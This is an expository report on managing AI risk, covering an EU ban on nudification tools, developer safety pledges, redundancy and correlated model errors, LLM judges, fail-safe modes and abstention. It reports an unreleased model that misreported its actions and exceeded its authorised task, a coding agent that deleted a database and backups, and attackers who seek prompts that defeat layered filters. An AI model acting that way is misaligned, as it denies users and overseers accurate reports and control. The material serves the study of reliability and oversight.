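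In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The change followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, describe large numbers of sexualised fake images of women and girls appearing after Grok gained picture editing in late December 2025. Existing EU law required platforms to remove illegal content once they became aware of it, and required the largest ones to assess risks in advance, but it did not cover images that were never shared on a platform. In March, the European Commission told members of the European Parliament that the AI Act did not ban such systems, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026).

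Supporters of the new bans relied on both parts of the argument for avoidance. TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* reports that Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the law, said victims had been left to seek a remedy "if they discovered an image like this". Many victims may never discover such an image. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, said that removing content after the harm was done was not enough, according to Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026). Deleting a post doesn't delete the copies others have saved or undo the humiliation of the person shown.

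The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars providers from selling or putting into service a system intended to generate the prohibited material. The provider of any other system breaks the rule only if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. A user is liable only for producing such material on purpose. The recitals, which explain the lawmakers' reasons, add that providers may still develop the technical capability.

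So the law requires avoidance for purpose-built "nudification" apps and restriction for general image tools. The safeguards listed in the recitals include cleaning the training data in advance, as well as content filters and abuse detection, which have to recognise a bad request or image. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, suggests that a provider relying only on contract terms would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, McNamara called the measure "an outright ban", which fits the purpose-built apps. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority said it was "not a strict prohibition", which fits the general tools, in an interview for Soares (2026), *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*.

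The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. Draft guidelines on the bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Enforcement is the weak point. In June, Soares found that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers they needed, and Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) questions how regulators will deal with platforms hosted outside the EU. The bans also rely on detection, because an authority must find an unlawful app before it can act.

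### Developers' pledges and a cancelled release

A developer can abandon its own commitment without waiting for a legislature. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of increasingly capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change accepts the objection about rivals, but it also removes the commitment in a close race, when a developer is most tempted to cut corners.

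Seven months later, on 28 September, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for more complex work with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work to the user.

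These failures support the case for avoidance. A user who gives an agent a long task often relies on the agent's own report to learn what happened, so an inaccurate report can hide the other failures. OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up a planned launch because of it, which is better evidence of restraint than a pledge.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the release covered only one model. The company had added two models to its GPT-6 range the week before and said that more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It kept GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an upgrade rather than the whole product. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself, and outsiders cannot tell from one cancelled release how many of the models it did release came close to the limit.

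Cancelling a release also does not remove the risk of running the model inside the company. The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches both happened during OpenAI's own tests. For a model that can act on the internet, the risk begins when the developer first runs it with access to tools.

A halt to training and testing addresses that exposure more directly. In the same week as the cancelled release, Israel National News reported that OpenAI had temporarily stopped training some of its most advanced models. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the company said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. By then, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both called for slower AI development. OpenAI's condition at least ties the end of the pause to safeguards it expects to gain from waiting, but OpenAI decides when the condition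 is met.

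## Redundancy: backups, second opinions and layers of defence

A firm that uses an AI system can guard against its failures with redundancy. Redundancy helps less when components tend to fail together, and AI components do so more often than they would if their failures were independent.

### Kinds of redundancy

Redundant components can be identical or diverse. Identical copies, such as two hard disks of the same make, protect against faults that strike one of them by chance, but not against a design flaw, because every copy has it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that this is why the success of duplicated hardware does not carry over directly to software. Parts that wear out can fail independently of one another, but software fails because of design faults.

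If an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, a second copy will give the same wrong answer to the same input. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question differently on a second run. Asking it several times and taking the most common answer removes some chance errors, but not the errors it makes on most runs.

Designers can combine the components, identical or diverse, in several ways:

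| Arrangement | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Three or more components do the job and the majority decides | Three models classify an invoice |
| Comparison | Two components do the job and a disagreement stops it | Two models read a scan, and a doctor reviews any case where they differ |
| Standby backup | A spare takes over after someone or something discovers a failure | Staff process orders by hand when the model is down |
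| Layered barriers | Different safeguards stand one behind another | A filter on requests, a filter on answers, and limited access to files |

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two early systems that compared the outputs of two programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red when the programs disagreed. Both designs need a safe action to take after a disagreement, and neither helps when the two programs give the same wrong output.

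A standby backup may have stopped working long before anyone needs it. If a backup silently breaks at a rate of $\lambda$ per year and someone tests and repairs it every $T$ years, it is broken about $\lambda T/2$ of the time. A backup with a 10% chance per year of silently breaking is therefore unusable about 5% of the time with yearly tests and about 0.4% of the time with monthly tests.

### The gain from independence

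Suppose each of two components fails on 1% of tasks, and either one working is enough to prevent harm. If their failures are independent, the chance that one fails is the same whether or not the other has failed. The chance that both fail is then

$$p \times p = 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or 0.01%. With $n$ components it is $p^n$, so a third component brings the figure down to one in a million.

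Voting gains less. A majority vote among three components goes wrong if at least two fail, which happens with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.03\%$$

This is about three times the figure for two components of which only one needs to work. Designers still use voting because, when two components disagree, their outputs don't show which is right.

Voting also helps only if each component is right more often than wrong. Suppose a model gets a question wrong on 20% of runs. Taking the majority of three runs cuts the error rate to about 10%. If the model gets the question wrong on 60% of runs, the majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time, and more runs raise the error rate further.

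### Shared causes and the beta factor

Nuclear engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s to account for common-cause failures. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the components at once. The rest are independent. For two components, the chance that both fail is approximately

$$P = \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2$$

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. If $p$ is 1% and 10% of failures are shared, the pair's failure rate is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. That is about eleven times the rate if failures were independent, but still far lower than the rate for one component alone.

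| Number of components | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% |

When components share some failures, adding a third barely reduces the rate at which all components fail together, because no number of copies can bring that rate below $\beta p$. Making the two existing components more different reduces it much more. If only 1% of failures were shared, two components would both fail on about 0.02% of tasks.

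The model simplifies by assuming that a shared cause disables every component. It also suggests that components with nothing in common fail independently, which is wrong when some tasks are harder than others. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a separately built component fails on a given task. The average failure rate $p$ is the average of $\theta$ over all tasks, and the chance that two such components both fail is the average of $\theta^2$:

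$$E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Suppose 10% of tasks are hard, and two components each fail on 10% of the hard tasks and never on the easy ones. Each component then fails on 1% of all tasks. Both fail on 1% of the hard tasks, or 0.1% of all tasks, which is ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. The components share no parts, and the extra joint failures occur only because the same tasks are hard for both.

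### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority's output. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and cost was a major obstacle because N versions cost about N times as much as one. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in an experiment published in 1986.

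Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more random cases and compared the outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

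The program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two cases. If failures were independent, the failure rates of the individual versions would lead us to expect only about 126 cases with more than one failure. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the assumption of independence.

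By their counts, a single version failed on average on about 700 of the million cases. In a group of three versions chosen at random, at least two would have failed on about 37 cases, so majority voting would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have cut failures by a factor of more than 600. This calculation assumes the vote fails whenever at least two versions fail, even if their wrong outputs differ.

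The students made some of the same mistakes. For instance, the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student checked whether the angle at one point was zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. One version failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. However, the same mistake doesn't always make versions fail on the same cases. Four students wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, but only eight cases made more than one version fail for this reason.

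About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and ordinary tests may catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones. If so, more testing could make each version better while raising the share of failures that the versions have in common.

Critics can object that the programmers were students and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson answer that the student with the most experience of such systems also made several of the common mistakes, and that firms would probably duplicate only small, critical parts of their software. They accept that the result may not hold for other applications. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some supporters of N-version programming, who had attacked the work, of making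 inaccurate statements about it. Professional programmers might well have made fewer mistakes, but their programs would still not fail independently unless they also stopped making the same mistakes. Voting was still worthwhile in the experiment, since it gave a 19-fold improvement.

Language models have made it much cheaper to produce extra versions of a program, and The Shape of Code reports that people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again. If one model writes them all, they may well be less diverse than the versions written by 27 students.

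### Shared errors among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They compared each pair of models using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 60% | 42% |
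| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Comparing two models' answers misses an error when both give the same wrong answer, and correlated errors make this more common. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If they err independently and choose at random among three wrong options, they are both wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.33%. If instead they are both wrong on 4% of questions and agree on 60% of those, they give the same wrong answer on 2.4% of questions, about seven times as many.

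Pairs of models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on their errors more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, on Hugging Face, architecture and size. A firm that replaces two weak models with two strong ones should therefore see fewer errors, but the two models may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

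Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because wrong options in a multiple-choice test are often written to tempt people who half know the subject. Careful human candidates would also agree on many errors. Mistakes in the answer key would raise the figures too, because two models that gave the correct answer would count as sharing an error. This would affect accurate models most. The leaderboards contain exam questions, so the results may differ for agents doing long tasks.

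Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random and independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is less likely to get an interview elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

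### Models that check other models

Many developers use one language model to judge another's answers. This works as a second opinion only if the judge can detect the other model's mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers designed a measure of similarity that allows for this:

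$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the agreement observed between two models, based on the probability each gives to every option. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. For example, two independent models that are right 90% of the time on four-option questions should agree on about 81% of them. If they agree on 90%, $\kappa$ is about 0.46. A $\kappa$ of zero means the two models agree no more than independent models would.

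Nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Better models might both deserve higher marks and resemble the judges more, but controlling for accuracy still left a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

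One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so the judge had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. They also underrated more accurate models, because they rejected correct answers they didn't know. The second error matters if developers use today's models to check stronger ones. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

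Both papers cover older models and questions with known answers. Neither shows how well a judge would do if it could run a program, look up a source or inspect a database, which would give it evidence from outside its own training.

### Dependence on a few providers

Firms often buy AI products from different sellers without knowing which model each product uses. Three products built on the same model provide no redundancy against a flaw in that model. An outage, a faulty update or a stolen password at one provider may also affect every product that relies on it. Many customers may then suffer losses on the same day, which is also a problem for their insurers.

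Using a second provider protects against an outage or a bad update at the first, but it protects less against wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that when two models came from the same company, this raised their agreement on errors by about seven percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and two on HELM. Both effects are small compared with the agreement that remains between models from different companies.

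A different brand doesn't guarantee a different model. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A buyer who wants diversity should therefore ask the sellers which models they use and also compare the products' mistakes on the same test cases.

### Layers of defence

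Layered barriers differ from voting copies because each layer does a different job. A chatbot's developer might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add one filter for incoming requests and another for outgoing answers. If each layer misses 10% of dangerous requests and the misses are independent, 0.1% get past all three.

Without independence, the calculation needs the miss rate of each layer on the cases that reach it:

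$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B)$$

$P(B \mid A)$ is the chance that layer B misses a request that layer A has already missed. These requests are likely to be unusually hard to recognise. If the second and third layers each miss half of what reaches them, 2.5% of dangerous requests get through, which is 25 times the first estimate. A developer should therefore test the second layer on requests that the first layer missed.

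Attackers are a greater problem because they search for requests that defeat every layer. A prompt that gets a model to break its rules may also get past a filter built on the same model. If the system's replies reveal which layer blocked a request, the attacker can work on the layers one at a time.

The safeguards at PocketOS had shared weaknesses. Both sets of written rules depended on the same model following them, and a single command could delete the database and the backups stored with it, though not Railway's off-site copies. Keeping backups physically and administratively separate can matter more than the number of copies, because a password that can be used to delete the original and every copy is a common cause of failure.

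Having several layers can also hide a failure in one of them. If the first filter stops working and the second catches everything, users notice nothing and the developer may leave the first broken. Recording what each layer catches and testing each one separately helps the developer find the broken filter before the second fails too.

### People as a backup

Many firms rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. People have different training from a model and often have information about the situation that the model lacks. But they may check less carefully with the system than they would without it.

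Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Suppose a screening tool misses 5% of tumours and a doctor working alone misses 10%. If the misses were independent, 0.5% of tumours would go undetected. If the doctor relies on the tool and finds only half of the tumours it misses, 2.5% go undetected, a rate that could not be predicted from the doctor's record of working alone.

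A person may also lose the ability to do the job alone. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool was introduced.

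Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the tool, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 of these examinations, so inexperience does not explain the result. With the tool switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also below the earlier rate, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

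The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. This was partly because Poland had suspended its national screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients also differed between the two periods, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill.

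In a later letter to the journal about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably takes over one of them. They did not consider this harmful in itself, provided hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

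A Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

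| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors, but neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. Some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

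The Polish study tested doctors who switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the tool is gone. Three months is also a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill, so reduced attention is a plausible explanation for the Polish result. Even a temporary loss would matter when doctors are the backup, because they have to take over on the day the tool fails, with no time to readjust.

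Having a person record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer keeps the two opinions more independent and the person in practice, but it saves less labour. If the AI improves detection, as it did for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, patients lose that benefit when doctors practise with it switched off.

### Measuring how much failures overlap

A firm can estimate how often two components fail together by running both on cases with known answers. Suppose the first fails on 100 of 10,000 cases and the second fails on 30 of those 100. The second then stops 70% of the first's failures, even if it is right on 99% of all cases.

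Two reviewers can also help estimate how many errors remain, even without an answer key. Suppose one finds 40 errors in a set of documents, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first reviewer's 40, or 60%. If the reviewers work independently, the second probably found about 60% of all the errors, so the total is about 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. Together they have found 46, so about four remain. If the reviewers overlook the same kinds of error, the true number is higher. With two copies of one model, the estimate could be close to zero even though many errors remain.

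Testing cannot establish that components fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli make this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. By the rule of three, showing that two components fail together less than once in a million tasks takes about three million trials without a joint failure. A firm that can run that many trials has tested the pair directly, so it doesn't need to assume independence.

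### Which differences help

| What differs | Failures it can catch | Failures it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gaps or errors in one model's data | False claims that appear in both sets of data |
| Developer | Outages, bad updates and flaws from one company's training | Mistakes that models from many companies make |
| Method | Errors that a calculation, database or fixed rule can expose | Errors of judgement that no rule covers |
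| Human or machine | Errors that are obvious to someone who knows the situation | Convincing errors, or any error when the person is tired or out of practice |

The evidence for these differences is uneven. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of a different developer and found it modest. They had no direct measure of how much training data two models shared, so the benefit of different data is mostly inferred. The colonoscopy studies cover one task and one kind of tool.

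The best check is often one that uses a different method, where one exists. A bookkeeping firm that uses a language model could ask a second model to check the first, or it could compare the ledger with the bank's record of payments. The bank's record does not depend on how either model was trained, so it can expose a payment that both models overlooked. It won't show that a real payment has been put in the wrong category, so the firm still needs an accountant to review a sample.

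Knight and Leveson drew a similar lesson from hardware. Hardware designers work out how components could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on separate teams happening to make different mistakes. For an AI system, this means listing what the components share, including the model, provider, passwords, source documents and instructions, which are easy to forget. If a firm gives three models and a human reviewer the same outdated tax rule, all four can apply it correctly and reach the same wrong amount.

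## Graceful degradation and safe states

Because backups, copies and reviewers can all fail together, designers also have to plan what a system does when it can no longer perform all its functions.

### Three ways to design for failure

A fail-safe system moves to a safe state when it fails. Leveson gives the example of a lift whose safety mechanism wedges into the guide rails if the hoist cables fail, so the passengers are stuck but don't fall. A fail-operational system, such as the controls of an airliner in flight, keeps working after a failure because stopping would be dangerous. A system that degrades gracefully gives up some functions and keeps the most important ones. Leveson mentions aircraft that are too unstable for a pilot to fly by hand and carry an analogue backup with fewer functions.

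| Design | After a failure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The system stops or waits | A safe state that it can reach in time |
| Fail-operational | Full service continues | A second component without the same fault |
| Graceful degradation | The most important functions continue | A ranking of functions and a way to drop the rest |

Leveson adds that moving a system to a safe state requires detecting the hazard early enough to act before the loss. At PocketOS, the coding agent deleted the database in nine seconds. No person could have switched the agent to a safer mode in that time, so it would have had to be in that mode already.

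Some systems have no safe state in which everything is off. A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically in an emergency, but its fuel keeps producing heat, so the shutdown is safe only if the cooling keeps running. Similarly, a hospital can safely switch off an AI system that sorts emergency calls only if people are ready to take over.

### A ladder of modes for an AI agent

A firm can prepare several modes for an agent and move it down when something goes wrong. For an AI bookkeeping assistant, they might look like this:

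| Mode | What happens | What triggers the move to this mode | Does the trigger need detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | The agent posts entries and pays invoices | The firm grants it after testing | No |
| Approval for each action | A person confirms every payment | A run of errors, or an unusual payee | Yes |
| Read-only | The agent reads the ledger and drafts reports | A monitor flags a forbidden action, or write access expires | Yes for the monitor, no for the expiry |
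| Simpler system | A program with fixed rules matches invoices to orders | The model is down, or its accuracy on test cases falls | Yes |
| Manual work | Staff do the bookkeeping | The simpler program can't handle the cases | Yes |
| Stop | Nobody pays anything | Someone suspects fraud or a corrupted ledger | Yes |

Most of these triggers depend on detection, and some failures are much easier to detect than others. Leveson describes the watchdog timer, which a working system must keep restarting. If the system freezes, the timer runs out and sets off a protective action. A watchdog would catch an agent that has crashed but not one that is paying the wrong supplier, because that agent would keep restarting the timer.

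Limits that apply all the time don't have this weakness, because they work even if nobody notices an error. For example, write access can expire after an hour, or the bank can refuse to let the agent pay out more than $5,000 a day. But if every payment goes to the wrong account and the firm checks its bank statement only once a month, the daily cap still allows a loss of about $150,000. The cap reduces the loss per day but doesn't help the firm detect the error sooner, so graceful degradation still depends partly on people noticing errors and reacting to them.

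Suppose a monitor notices 70% of dangerous failures in time, the switch to a lower mode works 99% of the time, and the lower mode then prevents harm in 95% of cases. The ladder prevents harm in

$$0.70 \times 0.99 \times 0.95 \approx 66\%$$

of dangerous failures. A perfect switch and a perfectly safe lower mode would raise this only to 70%, so the firm would gain more from better detection.

A more sensitive monitor usually raises more false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor flags 90% of dangerous actions and 2% of harmless ones, it flags about 21 actions in every 1,000, of which only about one is dangerous. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong may approve the next flagged action without looking, or turn the monitor off. Leveson notes that people are less likely to bypass a protection system if they can return to normal operation quickly and easily. She also warns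 against resuming where the system left off, since someone should first confirm that it is in a safe state. The bookkeeping firm would have to check which payments went through before giving the agent back its write access, which takes time.

Gutfraind and Bier suggest that software built on a language model could respond to an anomaly by switching to a safe state, such as handing over to a human. This is safe only if someone is available to intervene and can still do the work, and regular use of AI may weaken that ability.

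### Abstention and Chow's rule

A system can also degrade gracefully on individual cases. With abstention, also called the reject option, a model hands over doubtful cases and continues to process the others.

Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Neither figure is very informative without the other, because a model can get its selective risk close to zero by answering very few cases.

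Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, sets the point at which a model should refer a case. Let $p$ be the probability that its answer is right, $C_e$ the cost of an error and $C_r$ the cost of a referral. Answering costs $(1-p)C_e$ on average, so the model should refer the case when

$$(1-p)\,C_e > C_r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If an error costs $1,000 and a referral costs $50, the model should refer every case in which its confidence is below 1 − 50/1,000, or 95%.

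Suppose a firm has 1,000 invoices. The model is right 99% of the time on 800 of them and 79% of the time on the other 200.

| Policy | Coverage | Errors among answered cases | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 5% | $50,000 |
| Refer everything | 0% | None answered | $50,000 |
| Follow Chow's rule | 80% | 1% | $18,000 |

The saving comes from applying the threshold to each invoice. The model's average accuracy is exactly 95%, so a firm that looked only at the average would have no reason to prefer one of the first two policies over the other.

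The calculation assumes that the person who receives a referred case always decides it correctly. If that person is wrong in 2% of cases, a referral costs $50 + $20, or $70, and the threshold falls to 93%.

For very costly errors, the threshold becomes too high to verify by testing. If an error costs $1 million, the model should answer only when it is at least 99.995% likely to be right. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 60,000 correct answers in a row to support that figure. A firm that can't run such a test should refer all of these cases, or not use the model for them.

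### When the confidence is wrong

Chow's rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, but the model supplies only an estimate. A model is calibrated if its estimates match how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence.

If the model in the example assigns 99% confidence to all 1,000 invoices, it answers every one under the rule. The firm expects errors to cost $10,000, but they cost $50,000. If the model's confidence is too low, say 90% on the easy invoices and 79% on the hard ones, it refers everything, which also costs $50,000. In both cases the firm loses the whole benefit of the rule.

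A firm can partly correct a model's stated confidence by checking it against past cases with known answers. If answers with a stated confidence of 99% were right only 93% of the time, the firm should treat 99% as 93% and refer them for review. Sixty correct answers in a row at a given confidence level support an error rate of at most 5%. But a correction can't help if the model assigns the same confidence to easy and hard cases, because no threshold will separate them. The correction may also be wrong for cases unlike those the firm checked, such as invoices from a new supplier in another language.

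### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false answers to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the data contain no errors.

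In the second stage, developers adjust the model to improve its performance, which they measure partly with standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

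They also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their proposed remedy is to write a confidence threshold $t$ into each test question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. This is the same reasoning as Chow's. With a threshold of 95%, a wrong answer loses 19 points. In the invoice example, a correct answer saves the $50 that a referral would have cost, and a wrong one costs $950 more than a referral, which is 19 times as much.

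Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, support their case with mathematics and a survey of benchmarks. They did not train a model under the new scoring, so they don't show how much less it would guess. They also accept that the ideal penalty depends on how the model is used, since a wrong answer does more harm in some settings than in others.

### Tests of whether models abstain

The largest of these tests is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). It tests 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information. For example, one question gives a drug dose of 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but omits the dog's weight.

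For some datasets, the researchers took ordinary maths and science problems and deleted the information needed to solve them. They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out what was missing. Their main measure was recall, the share of such questions on which a model abstained.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Average recall was almost the same for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so larger models were hardly better.

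Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on maths and science questions, where reasoning training is meant to help. Giving one of the models more room to reason improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The written reasoning often contained expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answer.

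Telling models when to abstain made them abstain more often when they should, without causing many needless refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this solves the underlying problem, but it is easy for a firm to try.

The benchmark has limits. Another language model identified which responses were abstentions, and it agreed with human judgements on only 88% of a sample. The comparison of reasoning models rests mainly on two pairs of models. Chow's rule is meant for questions with a right answer that the model may miss, such as those about an invoice, but the benchmark uses questions with no right answer, such as one about a dog of unknown weight. A model could do well on one kind and badly on the other.

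*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the results with reasoning models. Its tests indicate that these models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain when it can't. If so, a developer with access to a model's internals might be able to build a better trigger than the model's own answer, though a customer who sees only the text could not.

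*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), a more recent study of small models only, reports an "FC rate" from 12.7% to 43.3% for ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. FC appears to stand for false commitment, meaning an answer where the model should have abstained. In four of the five model families, the larger model had the lower rate, which suggests size may help more than AbstentionBench found. In the fifth family, the rate rose with size, from 25.2% to 38.0%.

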